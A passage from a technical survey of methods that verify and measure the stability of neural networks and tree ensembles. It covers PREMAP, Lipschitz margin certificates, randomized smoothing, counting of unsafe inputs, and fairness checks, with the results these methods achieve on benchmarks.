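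PREMAP gives priority to cuts that divide the sampled inputs evenly, while PREMAP2 gives priority to units whose straight-line bounds are loose. One of its measures of looseness is the height of the upper line at h = 0, where the ReLU is 0. This height is −lu/(u − l), or about 0.13 for the undecided unit in the example on [0.3, 0.9]. PREMAP2 also skips slow calculations on parts that appear to contain nothing useful, and draws new samples when a part has too few. When Björklund and colleagues switched the improvements off one at a time, they found that the new way of choosing units helped the most.

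They tested both versions on 32 × 32 pixel photographs of traffic signs, with randomly placed patches from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels. A run succeeded if it covered 90% of the correctly classified patches within ten minutes. They also tested ProbSpec, which cuts only on inputs.

| Network | Method | Successful runs | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | ProbSpec | 29% | 396 s |
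| Fully connected | PREMAP | 50% | 310 s |
| Fully connected | PREMAP2 | 85% | 109 s |
| Convolutional | ProbSpec | 13% | 488 s |
| Convolutional | PREMAP | 36% | 392 s |
| Convolutional | PREMAP2 | 70% | 204 s |

The weak results for ProbSpec illustrate the problem with input cuts. With three colour values per pixel, even a 3 × 3 patch has 27 free inputs, and halving each input's range once gives 134 million boxes. Many of the ProbSpec successes were easy cases that needed no cuts.

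A successful run still leaves up to a tenth of the harmless patches uncovered, along with any patches that change the label. The run therefore measures how many patches are safe, but does not certify the sign against someone who deliberately designs a patch.

In one test, Björklund and colleagues used a triangular patch instead of a rectangular one to model a sunbeam falling on a stop sign. Sunlight only makes pixels brighter, so they let each affected pixel range from its original value up to white.

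PREMAP, the older method, can still outperform PREMAP2 when there are few inputs. On the task of rejoining a lead aircraft, PREMAP2 covered 47% of the region in ten minutes by cutting on neurons, while PREMAP had earlier covered 75% in about three minutes by cutting on inputs. The computers were different, but the likely reason for the gap is that one cut on an input can determine the states of many neurons at once.

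### The scale of network verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers that only return yes or no can handle larger networks. The main comparison of these tools is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of problems and seven competing tools. According to VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, the organisers scheduled the next edition for July 2026.

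Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. For image classifiers, the property usually concerns the permitted changes to one image:

| Problem set | Parameters in the network | Inputs | What one problem covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | One image, with changes to between one pixel and all of them |
| Residual networks, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | One image |
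| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | One image, with every pixel changing by up to 1/255 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state within fixed limits |

The tools may not be able to handle the largest network in a problem set. VGGNet16 was in the extended part of the competition, and the published totals cover only the regular part. In the regular part, the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,082. The transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team contributed them and kept them this small because transformers are difficult to verify.

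The safety certificates come closest to a data-independent analysis, because the property must hold at every state in the box and no test set is involved. Their contributors note that most other problem sets consider only small neighbourhoods of data points or part of the state space. However, the verifier only determines whether the property holds for the whole box. If the property fails at one state, the verifier returns that state as a counterexample but does not map the states where the property holds.

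Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best verifiers have converged on one design, which runs linear relaxation on GPUs and splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. PREMAP uses the same techniques, but its task is harder. A verifier can discard a part once the bounds prove that the property holds there, and can stop at the first counterexample. PREMAP has to continue on both sides of the decision boundary until its polytopes follow the boundary closely, which explains why its largest maps have eight inputs while verifiers work on images with thousands of inputs.

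## Reading stability from the classifier's score margin

PREMAP writes out its regions piece by piece. Other methods define a region by a condition on the classifier's scores, so we can test whether an input belongs to it by running the classifier and checking the condition. This works even for large photographs, but the certified region can be much smaller than the true stable set.

### The margin rule

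Take an input x whose label leads every rival by some amount. Suppose that each lead can change by at most L for every unit of distance that the input moves. After a move of length r, a lead of m is still at least m − L × r, which is positive as long as r is less than m/L. The smallest lead, called the margin, runs out first. The prediction is therefore constant at every point closer to x than

radius = margin / L.

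If the top score is 3.0, the next is 1.8 and L is 4, the margin is 1.2 and the radius is 0.3. For an attacker who can move an input by up to ε, the certified stable region is

{ x : margin(x) > L × ε }.

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) define L slightly differently in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks designed around this rule. Their L limits how fast the whole list of scores can change. Under straight-line (L2) distance, the difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the whole list, so they divide the margin by √2 × L.

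The small network from the previous section, s(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.2, has a slope of 1 between 0 and 0.5 and a slope of 0 elsewhere, so its L is 1. Its margin is the distance of s(x) from 0. If an attacker can change x by up to 0.05, the rule certifies every x below 0.15 or above 0.25. These points make up the whole stable set except for x = 0.15.

The rule requires a limit on distance, so it cannot certify anything against an L0 attacker, who can move a feature as far as they like. It also requires scores that change gradually, which rules out trees, because a tree's score jumps at its thresholds and so has no finite L.

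### When L is too large

After ordinary training, nobody knows a network's exact L. The usual estimate multiplies the layers' separate constants, which assumes that every layer's worst case occurs at the same input and in the same direction. In the small network, each of the two layers can stretch a change by √2, so the estimate is 2 instead of 1. The test then certifies only x below 0.1 or above 0.3.

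The error grows with depth. If every two layers doubled the estimate in this way, twenty layers would make it about a thousand times too high. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports a calculated bound of more than ten million for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With that L, even a margin of 10 gives a radius of less than a millionth.

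An exact L can also give radii that are far too small. At x = 2, the small network's score is 0.3, so the rule gives a radius of 0.3, but the nearest input with a different label is 1.8 away. The score is flat around x = 2, while L describes the steepest part of the whole function. Hein and Andriushchenko argue in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) that this problem affects the best classifiers most, since an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them.

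Their solution is to bound the steepness only within a distance R of the input. Calling this local bound L(x, R), they choose the R that gives the largest

radius = min( margin / L(x, R), R ).

The certified radius cannot exceed R because the local bound does not apply beyond that distance. For x = 2, we can choose R = 1.5. The score is flat from 0.5 to 3.5, so the certified radius is 1.5.

Hein and Andriushchenko compared local and global bounds on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The local bounds gave radii about 1.4 to 8 times as large as the global ones, depending on the dataset and the training method. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse for deep networks. But a local bound has to be recalculated for every input, while a global L is computed only once. Their local bound also covered only networks with one hidden layer.

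### Networks with a "no answer" label

Leino and colleagues kept the global constant and trained the network to make it small. They add an extra label, "no answer", to the network's outputs. If K_i is the most that label i's score can change per unit of distance, and j is the label with the highest score, then the score for "no answer" is

the largest value of s_i + (K_i + K_j) × ε over all rivals i.

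The "no answer" score is the strongest rival's score plus the most that label j's lead over it could shrink within distance ε. Suppose the top two scores are 3.0 and 1.8, and each can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. With ε = 0.2, "no answer" scores 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so the network gives its usual label. With ε = 0.4, "no answer" scores 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4 and wins. The network therefore gives a label only where the margin rule certifies it.

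The network therefore never gives two different ordinary labels to inputs that are at most 2ε apart, anywhere in the input space. If it gives both inputs a label, the point halfway between them is within ε of each, so the original network must give that point both inputs' labels. The two labels must then be the same. One of the inputs may still get "no answer", so an attacker can sometimes replace a label with a refusal.

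The same formula can turn an existing classifier into one that abstains, but with an L of ten million it would almost never answer. Training solves this problem. No training example has "no answer" as its correct label, so the ordinary training loss penalises every example that the network gets wrong or cannot certify. Reducing L or increasing the margins lowers the penalty. Leino and colleagues got better results from a loss with separate terms for accuracy and certification.

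On CIFAR-10, this lowered the upper bound on L from more than ten million to about 16. The lower bound was 11, so the estimate was at most about 1.4 times too high. Certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds.

They also proved that global constants are less limiting in principle than Hein and Andriushchenko had thought. For any finite set of points that local bounds can certify, there is another classifier that gives them the same labels and certifies them with a single global constant. Its score grows steadily with the distance from the boundaries between differently labelled points. The proof does not show that training can find such a classifier.

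A correct formula can still give false certificates if the software gets L wrong. Programs usually estimate how much a layer stretches its input by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's weights. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. With a true L of 4 and an estimate of 3.8, a margin of 1.2 would give a radius of 0.316 instead of 0.3. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that attackers could exploit unsound certificates from earlier programs. It presents a replacement written in Dafny, a programming language that can check proofs about code, and proves that the replacement is sound.

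### Layers that cannot amplify a change

Many newer networks are designed to have a small L. Multiplying vectors by an orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects them without changing the distances between them, so a layer that does this has a constant of exactly 1. The product of these constants is still 1 when many such layers are stacked.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices suitable during training. The simplest adds a penalty for departing from orthogonality, but it makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. The second computes each matrix from unrestricted parameters, using a formula that always returns a matrix whose constant is at most 1. The third starts with orthogonal matrices and restricts each training step to the set of orthogonal matrices.

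*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the third approach. It also replaces the usual image filters with an operation that shifts some features by one position, which leaves distances unchanged. LipNeXt has up to 2 billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this kind had 32 million or fewer.

This approach does not yet extend well to transformers. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so the output can change arbitrarily fast and no finite L exists. Researchers have designed substitutes for attention that have a finite L, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

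### The lowest safe threshold for a whole network

Under the margin rule, every prediction with a margin above L × ε is stable. If L is too high, so is this threshold. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) choose a label and a type of change, then look for the smallest margin above which no permitted change to any input with that label can alter the prediction. For the small network and changes of up to 0.05, that margin is about 0.05, while multiplying the layers' constants gives a threshold of 0.1.

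The tool VHAGaR encodes two copies of the network in one mixed-integer program, the kind of optimisation problem that Kantchelian and colleagues used for trees. One copy takes an arbitrary input and the other takes an altered version of it. The solver looks for the pair with the largest margin in the first copy but a different label in the second, so no such alteration can change the label of an input with a larger margin.

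VHAGaR speeds up the search in two ways:

- It works out how the two copies must relate. If the attacker can only blacken pixels, for example, a first-layer unit with positive weights on those pixels cannot rise.
- It runs a fast attack on up to 10,000 inputs at once. Any successful attack on an input with a high margin rules out all thresholds up to that margin.

The solver tightens an upper and a lower bound on the answer as it runs, so the operator can stop at any time and use the upper bound as a safe threshold. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested it on image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 units, using a three-hour time limit. The gap between the two bounds averaged 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, an existing verifier they adapted to the task.

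In one test, the attacker could blacken a 3 × 3 square at the centre of a digit image. VHAGaR found the exact margin above which this attack could never change the classification from 2 to 3. Methods that only sampled inputs gave a threshold about a third as high, which was too low to be safe. The exact threshold may be higher than people need in practice, because it has to hold for every possible image, including meaningless noise.

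In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) define the threshold with softmax, which converts the scores into confidences between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. They also join two copies of the network and check whether any input with confidence above the threshold has a close neighbour with a different label. Marabou can handle only functions made of straight pieces, so they approximate softmax with straight segments and allow for the error.

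Their networks had at most 50 units. A binary search took 45 seconds to find a threshold of 0.75 for a network that classifies credit risks.

A low threshold isn't always a good sign. With two labels, the higher confidence is always at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 excludes almost no inputs. Athavale and colleagues report that two of their two-label networks were robust at every confidence above 0.5. These networks' labels can therefore hardly depend on the numerical features, much like the output of the spam filter that labels every message legitimate. A high threshold can be just as uninformative, because a network that never reaches it passes automatically, as they acknowledge.

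The approximation also limits how many labels the method can handle. The paper's formula gives an error of about 0.17 for three labels and would give 0.5 for ten. The soundness proof covers only approximate confidences above 0.5, so the method could not certify a ten-label network at any threshold.

More recent work extends the method. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) presents a faster analysis for the same property and reports that earlier confidence-based verifiers were limited to tens of units. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) apply the property to tree ensembles in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*.

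### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing obtains a known L without restricting the network, by using it to build a new classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of the input. The smoothed classifier g predicts the label that f is most likely to give the noisy input.

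Suppose f gives its most likely label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's prediction is constant within the L2 radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If we know only p_A, we can safely assume that the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

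This is the margin rule with Φ⁻¹(p) as the score of each label. The noise ensures that each score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the difference between two scores changes by at most 2/σ. In the example, the scores are 1.28 and −1.28, so the margin is 2.56. With σ = 0.5, L is 2/0.5 = 4, and the radius is again 2.56/4 = 0.64.

The proof considers the worst classifier that f could be. Among all classifiers that give the top label with probability p at x, the one that loses it fastest has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. After a move of length r, its probability for that label is

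Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ converts a score back into a probability. In the example, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.61 after a move of 0.5, and reaches one half at 0.64. Since f could be this classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

The certificate applies to g, and f may still be unstable at x. To get the guarantee, an operator has to deploy g, which means running f on many noisy copies of each input. More noise can give larger radii, but it also hides detail that f uses, so accuracy falls.

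The certificate also holds only with a stated confidence, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. They cap the chance of a false certificate at 0.1% per input. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is only about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

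Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Predicting a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies, but the procedure gave no answer for 12% of the images.

### Certified accuracy up to 2026

Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. The table covers the 2021 networks of Leino and colleagues, LipNeXt from 2026, and the smoothed classifiers from 2019. All radii are L2 distances, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

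| Images | Method | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz, 2021 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz, 2026 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz, 2026 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Lipschitz, 2026 | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Lipschitz, 2021 | 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Lipschitz, 2026 | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
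| ImageNet | Lipschitz, 2026 | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz, 2026 | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 1 | 57% | 37% |

Part of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from extra training images that Hu and colleagues took from an image generator. Without these images, LipNeXt's best certified accuracy at 36/255 was 73.2%.

On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier of 2019 still leads LipNeXt by almost 15 percentage points at a radius of 1. The smoothed classifier's figures come from a sample of 500 images and allow for a small chance of error, but neither could explain a gap that large. LipNeXt's guarantees are certain, and it is faster because it needs only one run per image. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names both approaches as the current state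 of the art against L2 attackers.

The radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible levels. Within a radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one of these values by 36 levels, or all of them by about two thirds of a level. Changing every value by one full level requires a radius of about 55/255. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1 on ImageNet allows a change of about 8 levels in 1,000 pixels. A full-size ImageNet picture has about 50,000 pixels.

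## Measuring how much of the input space is stable

Certified accuracy describes the inputs in a test set. We may also want to know what share of the whole input space is stable, but we can't learn this from a verifier's yes-or-no answer. Nearly every useful classifier has some unstable points, so it fails a test of the whole space whether those points fill a thin strip or most of the space.

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks illustrate the problem. When the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the highest. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks break this rule for at least one input, and a verifier gives all 34 the same result. A follow-up paper, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues,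 2023), tested many of these networks on a million random inputs each and found that 0.15% to 2.8% of the inputs broke the rule, depending on the network.

We can define the stable share in the same way, using the rule that no permitted change to an input alters its label. This share takes more work to measure, because checking the rule at a single input requires a verifier, while checking an output takes one run of the network.

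### Volume, cells and data

There are three common ways to measure a region's share of the input space:

- *Volume* is the fraction of a chosen box that the region fills.
- *The cell count* is the fraction of cells in the threshold grid that contain part of the region.
- *The data share* is the fraction of realistic inputs, usually a test set, that fall in the region.

These measures can differ widely for the same classifier. For the four-leaf tree from earlier, with an attacker who can change one feature by up to 1, the unstable set fills 44 of the 240 units of area in our rectangle, or 18%. The thresholds make six cells, and four of them (67%) contain unstable inputs. The unstable share of the data is 0% if every real input has x2 above 9, but 100% if every real input has x1 in (9, 11] and x2 in (5, 8].

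Volume and cell counts can also change even when the classifier's predictions stay the same. If we extend the rectangle from x2 = 12 to x2 = 24, the unstable share of the area falls to 9%. If the tree also has two needless tests, x2 ≤ 2 and x2 ≤ 10, there are ten cells, and the unstable share of cells falls to 40%.

The data share estimates how many ordinary inputs an attacker could exploit, but it doesn't cover regions without data. Volume covers those regions, but it also counts combinations of feature values that never occur. A compromise is to weight the volume by how likely each input is. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a probability distribution over the inputs and computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe. How realistic that range is depends on how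 closely the distribution matches real inputs.

### Counting is harder than finding

Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the inputs that break a rule is #P-complete for neural networks. An NP problem such as 3-SAT involves deciding whether a solution exists, and the matching #P (pronounced "sharp P") problem involves counting the solutions. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and #P-complete if it is also in #P.

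Counting a formula's solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether it has any, and sometimes harder. For example, we can easily find a solution to "(a and b) or (c and not d) or …" by satisfying any one of the brackets, but counting all the solutions is #P-hard because the same solution can satisfy several brackets.

The proof for neural networks turns a 3-SAT instance into a network in which each solution corresponds to exactly one input that violates the property being checked, so the number of violating inputs equals the number of solutions. The tree ensembles that Kantchelian and colleagues built from 3-SAT give a similar result. Each feature has a single threshold at 0.5, so each cell of the grid represents one assignment of truth values, and the number of cells with a positive score equals the number of solutions.

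Marzari and colleagues also built an exact counter. It uses a verifier to check whether a box contains any input that violates the rule and any that satisfies it. If both exist, it cuts the box in half and repeats the check on each half. The counter took more than three hours on small networks with two inputs, and it did not finish within 24 hours on any network with five or more.

Estimating a share can still be easy, since 10,000 random inputs are enough to get within about one percentage point, however many features there are. But a sample of that size cannot distinguish a share of one in a billion from zero, and an attacker may need only one input. Guaranteeing an estimate within a fixed factor of the true count is also hard because the estimate would have to be zero exactly when the count is zero.

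CountingProVe, the approximate counter in the same paper, combines sampling with exact counting:

1. Sample some rule-breaking inputs and cut the box so that about half of them lie on each side.
2. Keep one side at random, and repeat until the box is small enough for an exact count.
3. After s cuts, multiply the count by 2^s.

Each rule-breaking input survives s random choices with probability 1/2^s, so the result is correct on average even if the cuts are badly placed. To get a lower bound, CountingProVe runs the procedure 350 times, reduces each result slightly and keeps the smallest. The bound is too high only if all 350 reduced results are too high, and the probability of that is below 1%. Running the procedure on the inputs that obey the rule gives an upper bound on the number that break it.

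For one ACAS Xu network, this took four hours and put the share of rule-breaking inputs between 2.35% and 5.22%. In the follow-up paper, testing a million random inputs took half a second and gave an estimate of 2.65%, with a likely error of about 0.04 percentage points. CountingProVe may be more useful for shares too small for ordinary sampling to detect.

### Accepting boxes after sampling them

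A percentage does not tell an operator where the safe inputs are. The follow-up paper by Marzari and colleagues presents ε-ProVe, which returns a list of boxes:

1. Draw n random inputs from a box and run the network on them.
2. If all of them obey the rule, accept the box as safe. If all of them break it, mark the box as unsafe.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in two and test each part.
4. Stop cutting at a minimum size, and leave any undecided boxes out of the safe list.

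If less than a fraction R of a box obeys the rule, a random input from the box obeys it with probability below R, and n independent random inputs all obey it with probability below Rⁿ. So if all n sampled inputs obey the rule, we can state with confidence 1 − Rⁿ that at least a fraction R of the box does too. For R = 0.995, 919 samples give 99% confidence.

Each box tested is another chance to accept a box wrongly. With 919 samples per box, up to 100 boxes in 10,000 could be wrongly accepted on average. Marzari and colleagues use 3,500 samples per box, which keeps the chance of any wrong acceptance among 10,000 boxes below 0.03%.

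**An accepted box can still contain exceptions.** ε-ProVe allows them in up to 0.5% of the box's volume. When the researchers ran an exact counter on all 252 accepted boxes for one network, they found exceptions in two, filling 0.03% and 0.05% of their respective volumes. This is well within the limit, but it means that ε-ProVe is not sound. PREMAP, by contrast, is designed to produce pieces with no exceptions.

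In high dimensions, 0.5% of the volume can be a large region. One of the test networks steers a robot using 22 inputs. A smaller box that spans 79% of each input's range has only 0.5% of the full box's volume, because 0.79^22 is about 0.005. If an attacker can change every feature by up to δ, a single exception also makes every correctly handled input within δ of it unstable. The unstable share of an accepted box can therefore be far more than 0.5%.

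The table compares the safe share ε-ProVe found against a reference value, which comes from the exact counter for the first network and from a million samples for the others.

| Network | Inputs | Boxes | Safe share found | Reference | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation, first network | 22 | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% | 61 s |
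| Robot navigation, third network | 22 | 845 | 53.0% | 55.9% | 76 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 27 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.8 | 5 | 1,101 | 97.5% | 98.1% | 9 s |

On average, ε-ProVe found 1.27% less safe space than the reference. This is precise enough to locate most of the safe space but not always to rank networks. It found slightly more safe space for ACAS Xu 2.8 than for 2.1, even though 2.8 broke the rule more than twice as often in sampling (1.94% against 0.75%).

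ε-ProVe can also return so many small boxes that it runs out of memory, according to Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. Their successor, RF-ProVe, trains many random decision trees on sampled inputs and takes the leaves that contain only inputs with the desired output. It tests each of these boxes with the same sampling rule and discards any that fail. They report that this gives fewer boxes than earlier methods, but each box can still contain exceptions.

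### Counting cells in tree ensembles

For tree ensembles, we can count the cells of the threshold grid. XCount, a tool by Naik and colleagues, encodes each cell with one bit per threshold. The user chooses some features, how many of their bits may change, and a score gap. A cell is *sensitive* if a permitted change leads to a cell whose total score differs by more than the gap.

Their small example has two trees and two features, with thresholds at 3 and 4 on f0 and at 2 and 3 on f1, which makes nine cells. Suppose f0 may cross one threshold and the gap is 80. When f1 is below 2, the score is 70 for f0 below 3 and −15 for f0 from 3 to 4. These scores differ by 85, so both cells are sensitive. No other cell is, so the sensitive share is 2/9, or 22%. If both features ranged from 0 to 10, the same two cells would fill only 8% of the area.

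This notion of sensitivity differs from stability under small numeric changes in two ways. First, XCount compares scores, so it would count a change from 5 to 90 even if both scores gave the same label, but not a change from 10 to −10. A count of zero therefore does not prove that the labels are stable. Second, it measures distance in thresholds crossed, so a high count does not show that small changes can alter the labels. An input with f0 = 0 is in a sensitive cell, although f0 would have to rise by 3 to reach the next cell. An attacker who could change f0 by at most 0.5 could exploit the drop from 70 to −15 only when f0 started between 2.5 and 3.5, which is 2% of the area.

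XCount computes the count in four steps:

1. *Split the problem.* It lists the valid settings of the chosen features' bits and pairs those that differ by no more than the permitted number of bits. In the example, f0 has three settings, which form two neighbouring pairs.
2. *Compare the scores.* For each pair, it fixes the two settings in every tree and removes the branches they rule out. It then subtracts one version of each tree from the other and adds up the differences.
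3. *Count the sensitive cells.* It stores the total difference as a decision diagram, a flow chart that tests the remaining bits in a fixed order and stores repeated parts only once. It can count the combinations that exceed the gap by working back from the ends of the chart, without listing them.
4. *Merge the counts.* The same cell can be sensitive in several pairs, so adding the counts would include it more than once. XCount uses sampling to avoid this.

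To merge the pairs, XCount keeps a random sample of sensitive cells in which every cell has the same expected number of copies. Before sampling from a new pair, it removes any cells in the sample that the new pair covers, so each cell can enter the final sample only through the last pair that contains it. If the sample grows too large, XCount discards about half of it and halves the sampling rate. At the end, it estimates the number of sensitive cells by dividing the sample size by the sampling rate. For example, 5,000 cells at a rate of 1 in 1,024 give an estimate of 5.12 million.

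The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. Naik and colleagues set both to 0.1, which limits the sample to about 6,600 cells. Where they could compute the exact count, 99% of the estimates were within 10% of it. XCount solved about twice as many test cases as Ganak, the best alternative, and about ten times as many as a method that builds one large decision diagram.

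Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit-scoring model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. The rule would have to specify how this share is measured, since a developer could lower the share of sensitive cells by adding needless thresholds elsewhere. Naik and colleagues avoid this problem when comparing models by using a single grid that contains every model's thresholds. They found that stronger regularisation, a training penalty on complex trees, tended to reduce the number of sensitive cells with almost no change in accuracy.

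### Bounding the stable volume

BoxQTE, a tool by Zhao and colleagues, measures the volume of input space that is stable under small numeric changes. A solver lists the combinations of leaves that an input can reach, and each combination defines a box of inputs with one label. For each box, BoxQTE finds the boxes with the other label that lie within the permitted change and expands them by that amount. The parts of the original box that the expanded boxes overlap are unstable.

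BoxQTE provides guaranteed bounds on the stable share of the input space at any point during its run. If it has examined 80% of the volume and found 75% of the total to be stable and 5% unstable, the stable share must be between 75% and 95%. It examines the largest boxes first so that the bounds tighten quickly.

Zhao and colleagues tested BoxQTE on boosted ensembles of 50 trees of depth 3, with 6 to 20 features. In five tests where every numerical feature could change by up to 10% of its range, BoxQTE computed the exact stable share in 40 seconds to 9 minutes per test. The 2022 analysis took about 16 minutes on 17 trees of the same depth, though with different data and a different attacker. Much larger models are still impractical because the number of boxes grows exponentially.

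### When the change is to a protected attribute

The same measures apply to the fairness checks mentioned earlier, in which only a protected attribute, such as sex, can change. The stable set then contains everyone the model treats fairly in this sense, and discrimination may occur anywhere outside it.

In their fairness paper, Calzavara and colleagues used their stability analysis to measure the possibly unfair share in two ways, on test records and on 100,000 random inputs. These are some of their results for forests of five trees, with sex as the protected attribute:

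| Dataset | Depth | Test records possibly unfair | Random inputs possibly unfair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (income) | 5 | 0.3% | 34.8% |
| Adult (income) | 6 | 0.4% | 11.3% |
| German (credit) | 5 | 23.0% | 34.9% |
| Health | 5 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Health | 6 | 1.8% | 20.9% |

The two measures rank the Adult models differently, with the deeper forest slightly worse on test records but much better on random inputs. Test records better represent the people the model usually assesses, but they may include few members of a small minority, which is one reason the researchers wanted guarantees for the whole space.

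Calzavara and colleagues make the regions readable by turning them into short rules. Suppose the analysis returns two possibly unfair boxes, (1, 5] × (3, 8] and (4, 7] × (2, 6]. The algorithm first tests single conditions and finds that x1 ≤ 1, x1 > 7, x2 ≤ 2 and x2 > 8 each avoid both boxes. It then combines conditions that failed on their own and finds that "x1 > 5 and x2 > 6" also guarantees fairness. For forests of 13 trees, ten rules were enough to prove fairness for about 90% of the test records in Adult and Health. For German, 20 rules covered about 80%.

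Zhao and colleagues used BoxQTE to find examples of unfair treatment. On a credit dataset, changing a person's age could alter the decision in only 0.04% of the input space. BoxQTE mapped this region and drew nearly a million cases from it in 32 seconds, while the best of four existing testing tools found 1,930 in an hour.

On the Adult data, BoxQTE found the model completely fair with respect to race and gender in less than a tenth of a second, probably because none of the model's trees tests either attribute. The model could still treat men and women differently on average by using marital status or occupation, because this definition of fairness holds those features fixed.

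## Using stable regions to certify resistance to attack

Researchers usually measure a classifier's resistance to attack by its robustness on a test set. Calzavara and colleagues developed their stability analysis because they consider this score unreliable. In their two-feature example, the same tree scores 0.7 on one test set and 0.4 on a nearly identical one.

### How much the score varies on real data

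To find out whether this also happens with real classifiers, Calzavara and colleagues trained forests of seven trees on four datasets and let the attacker change one feature. They then made 100 new versions of each test set by replacing every record with a random neighbour, in which each feature could differ by up to ε on a scale from 0 to 1. They kept only the versions on which accuracy stayed roughly the same. These are the lowest and highest scores for the largest ε they tried on each dataset:

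| Dataset | ε | Accuracy, ordinary forest | Robustness, ordinary forest | Robustness, TREANT forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.04 | 0.688 to 0.727 | 0.630 to 0.701 | 0.675 to 0.734 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.04 | 0.768 to 0.775 | 0.650 to 0.686 | 0.703 to 0.723 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.08 | 0.933 to 0.970 | 0.904 to 0.963 | 0.904 to 0.956 |
| Sensorless | 0.06 | 1.000 | 0.975 to 0.989 | 0.962 to 0.999 |

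Robustness varied by up to 0.07 and accuracy by up to 0.04. Training with TREANT, which is meant to produce models that withstand evasion, did not remove the variation.

The largest range, 0.07 on Diabetes, is weak evidence because the test set has about 154 records. That range amounts to 11 patients, and a new random sample of 154 patients could easily shift the score that much by chance. Cod-RNA is better evidence because its test set has nearly 12,000 records, so chance would shift the score by less than 0.01 either way. The ordinary forest's robustness on Cod-RNA fell from 0.686 on the original records to 0.650 on the worst version.

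### Resilience

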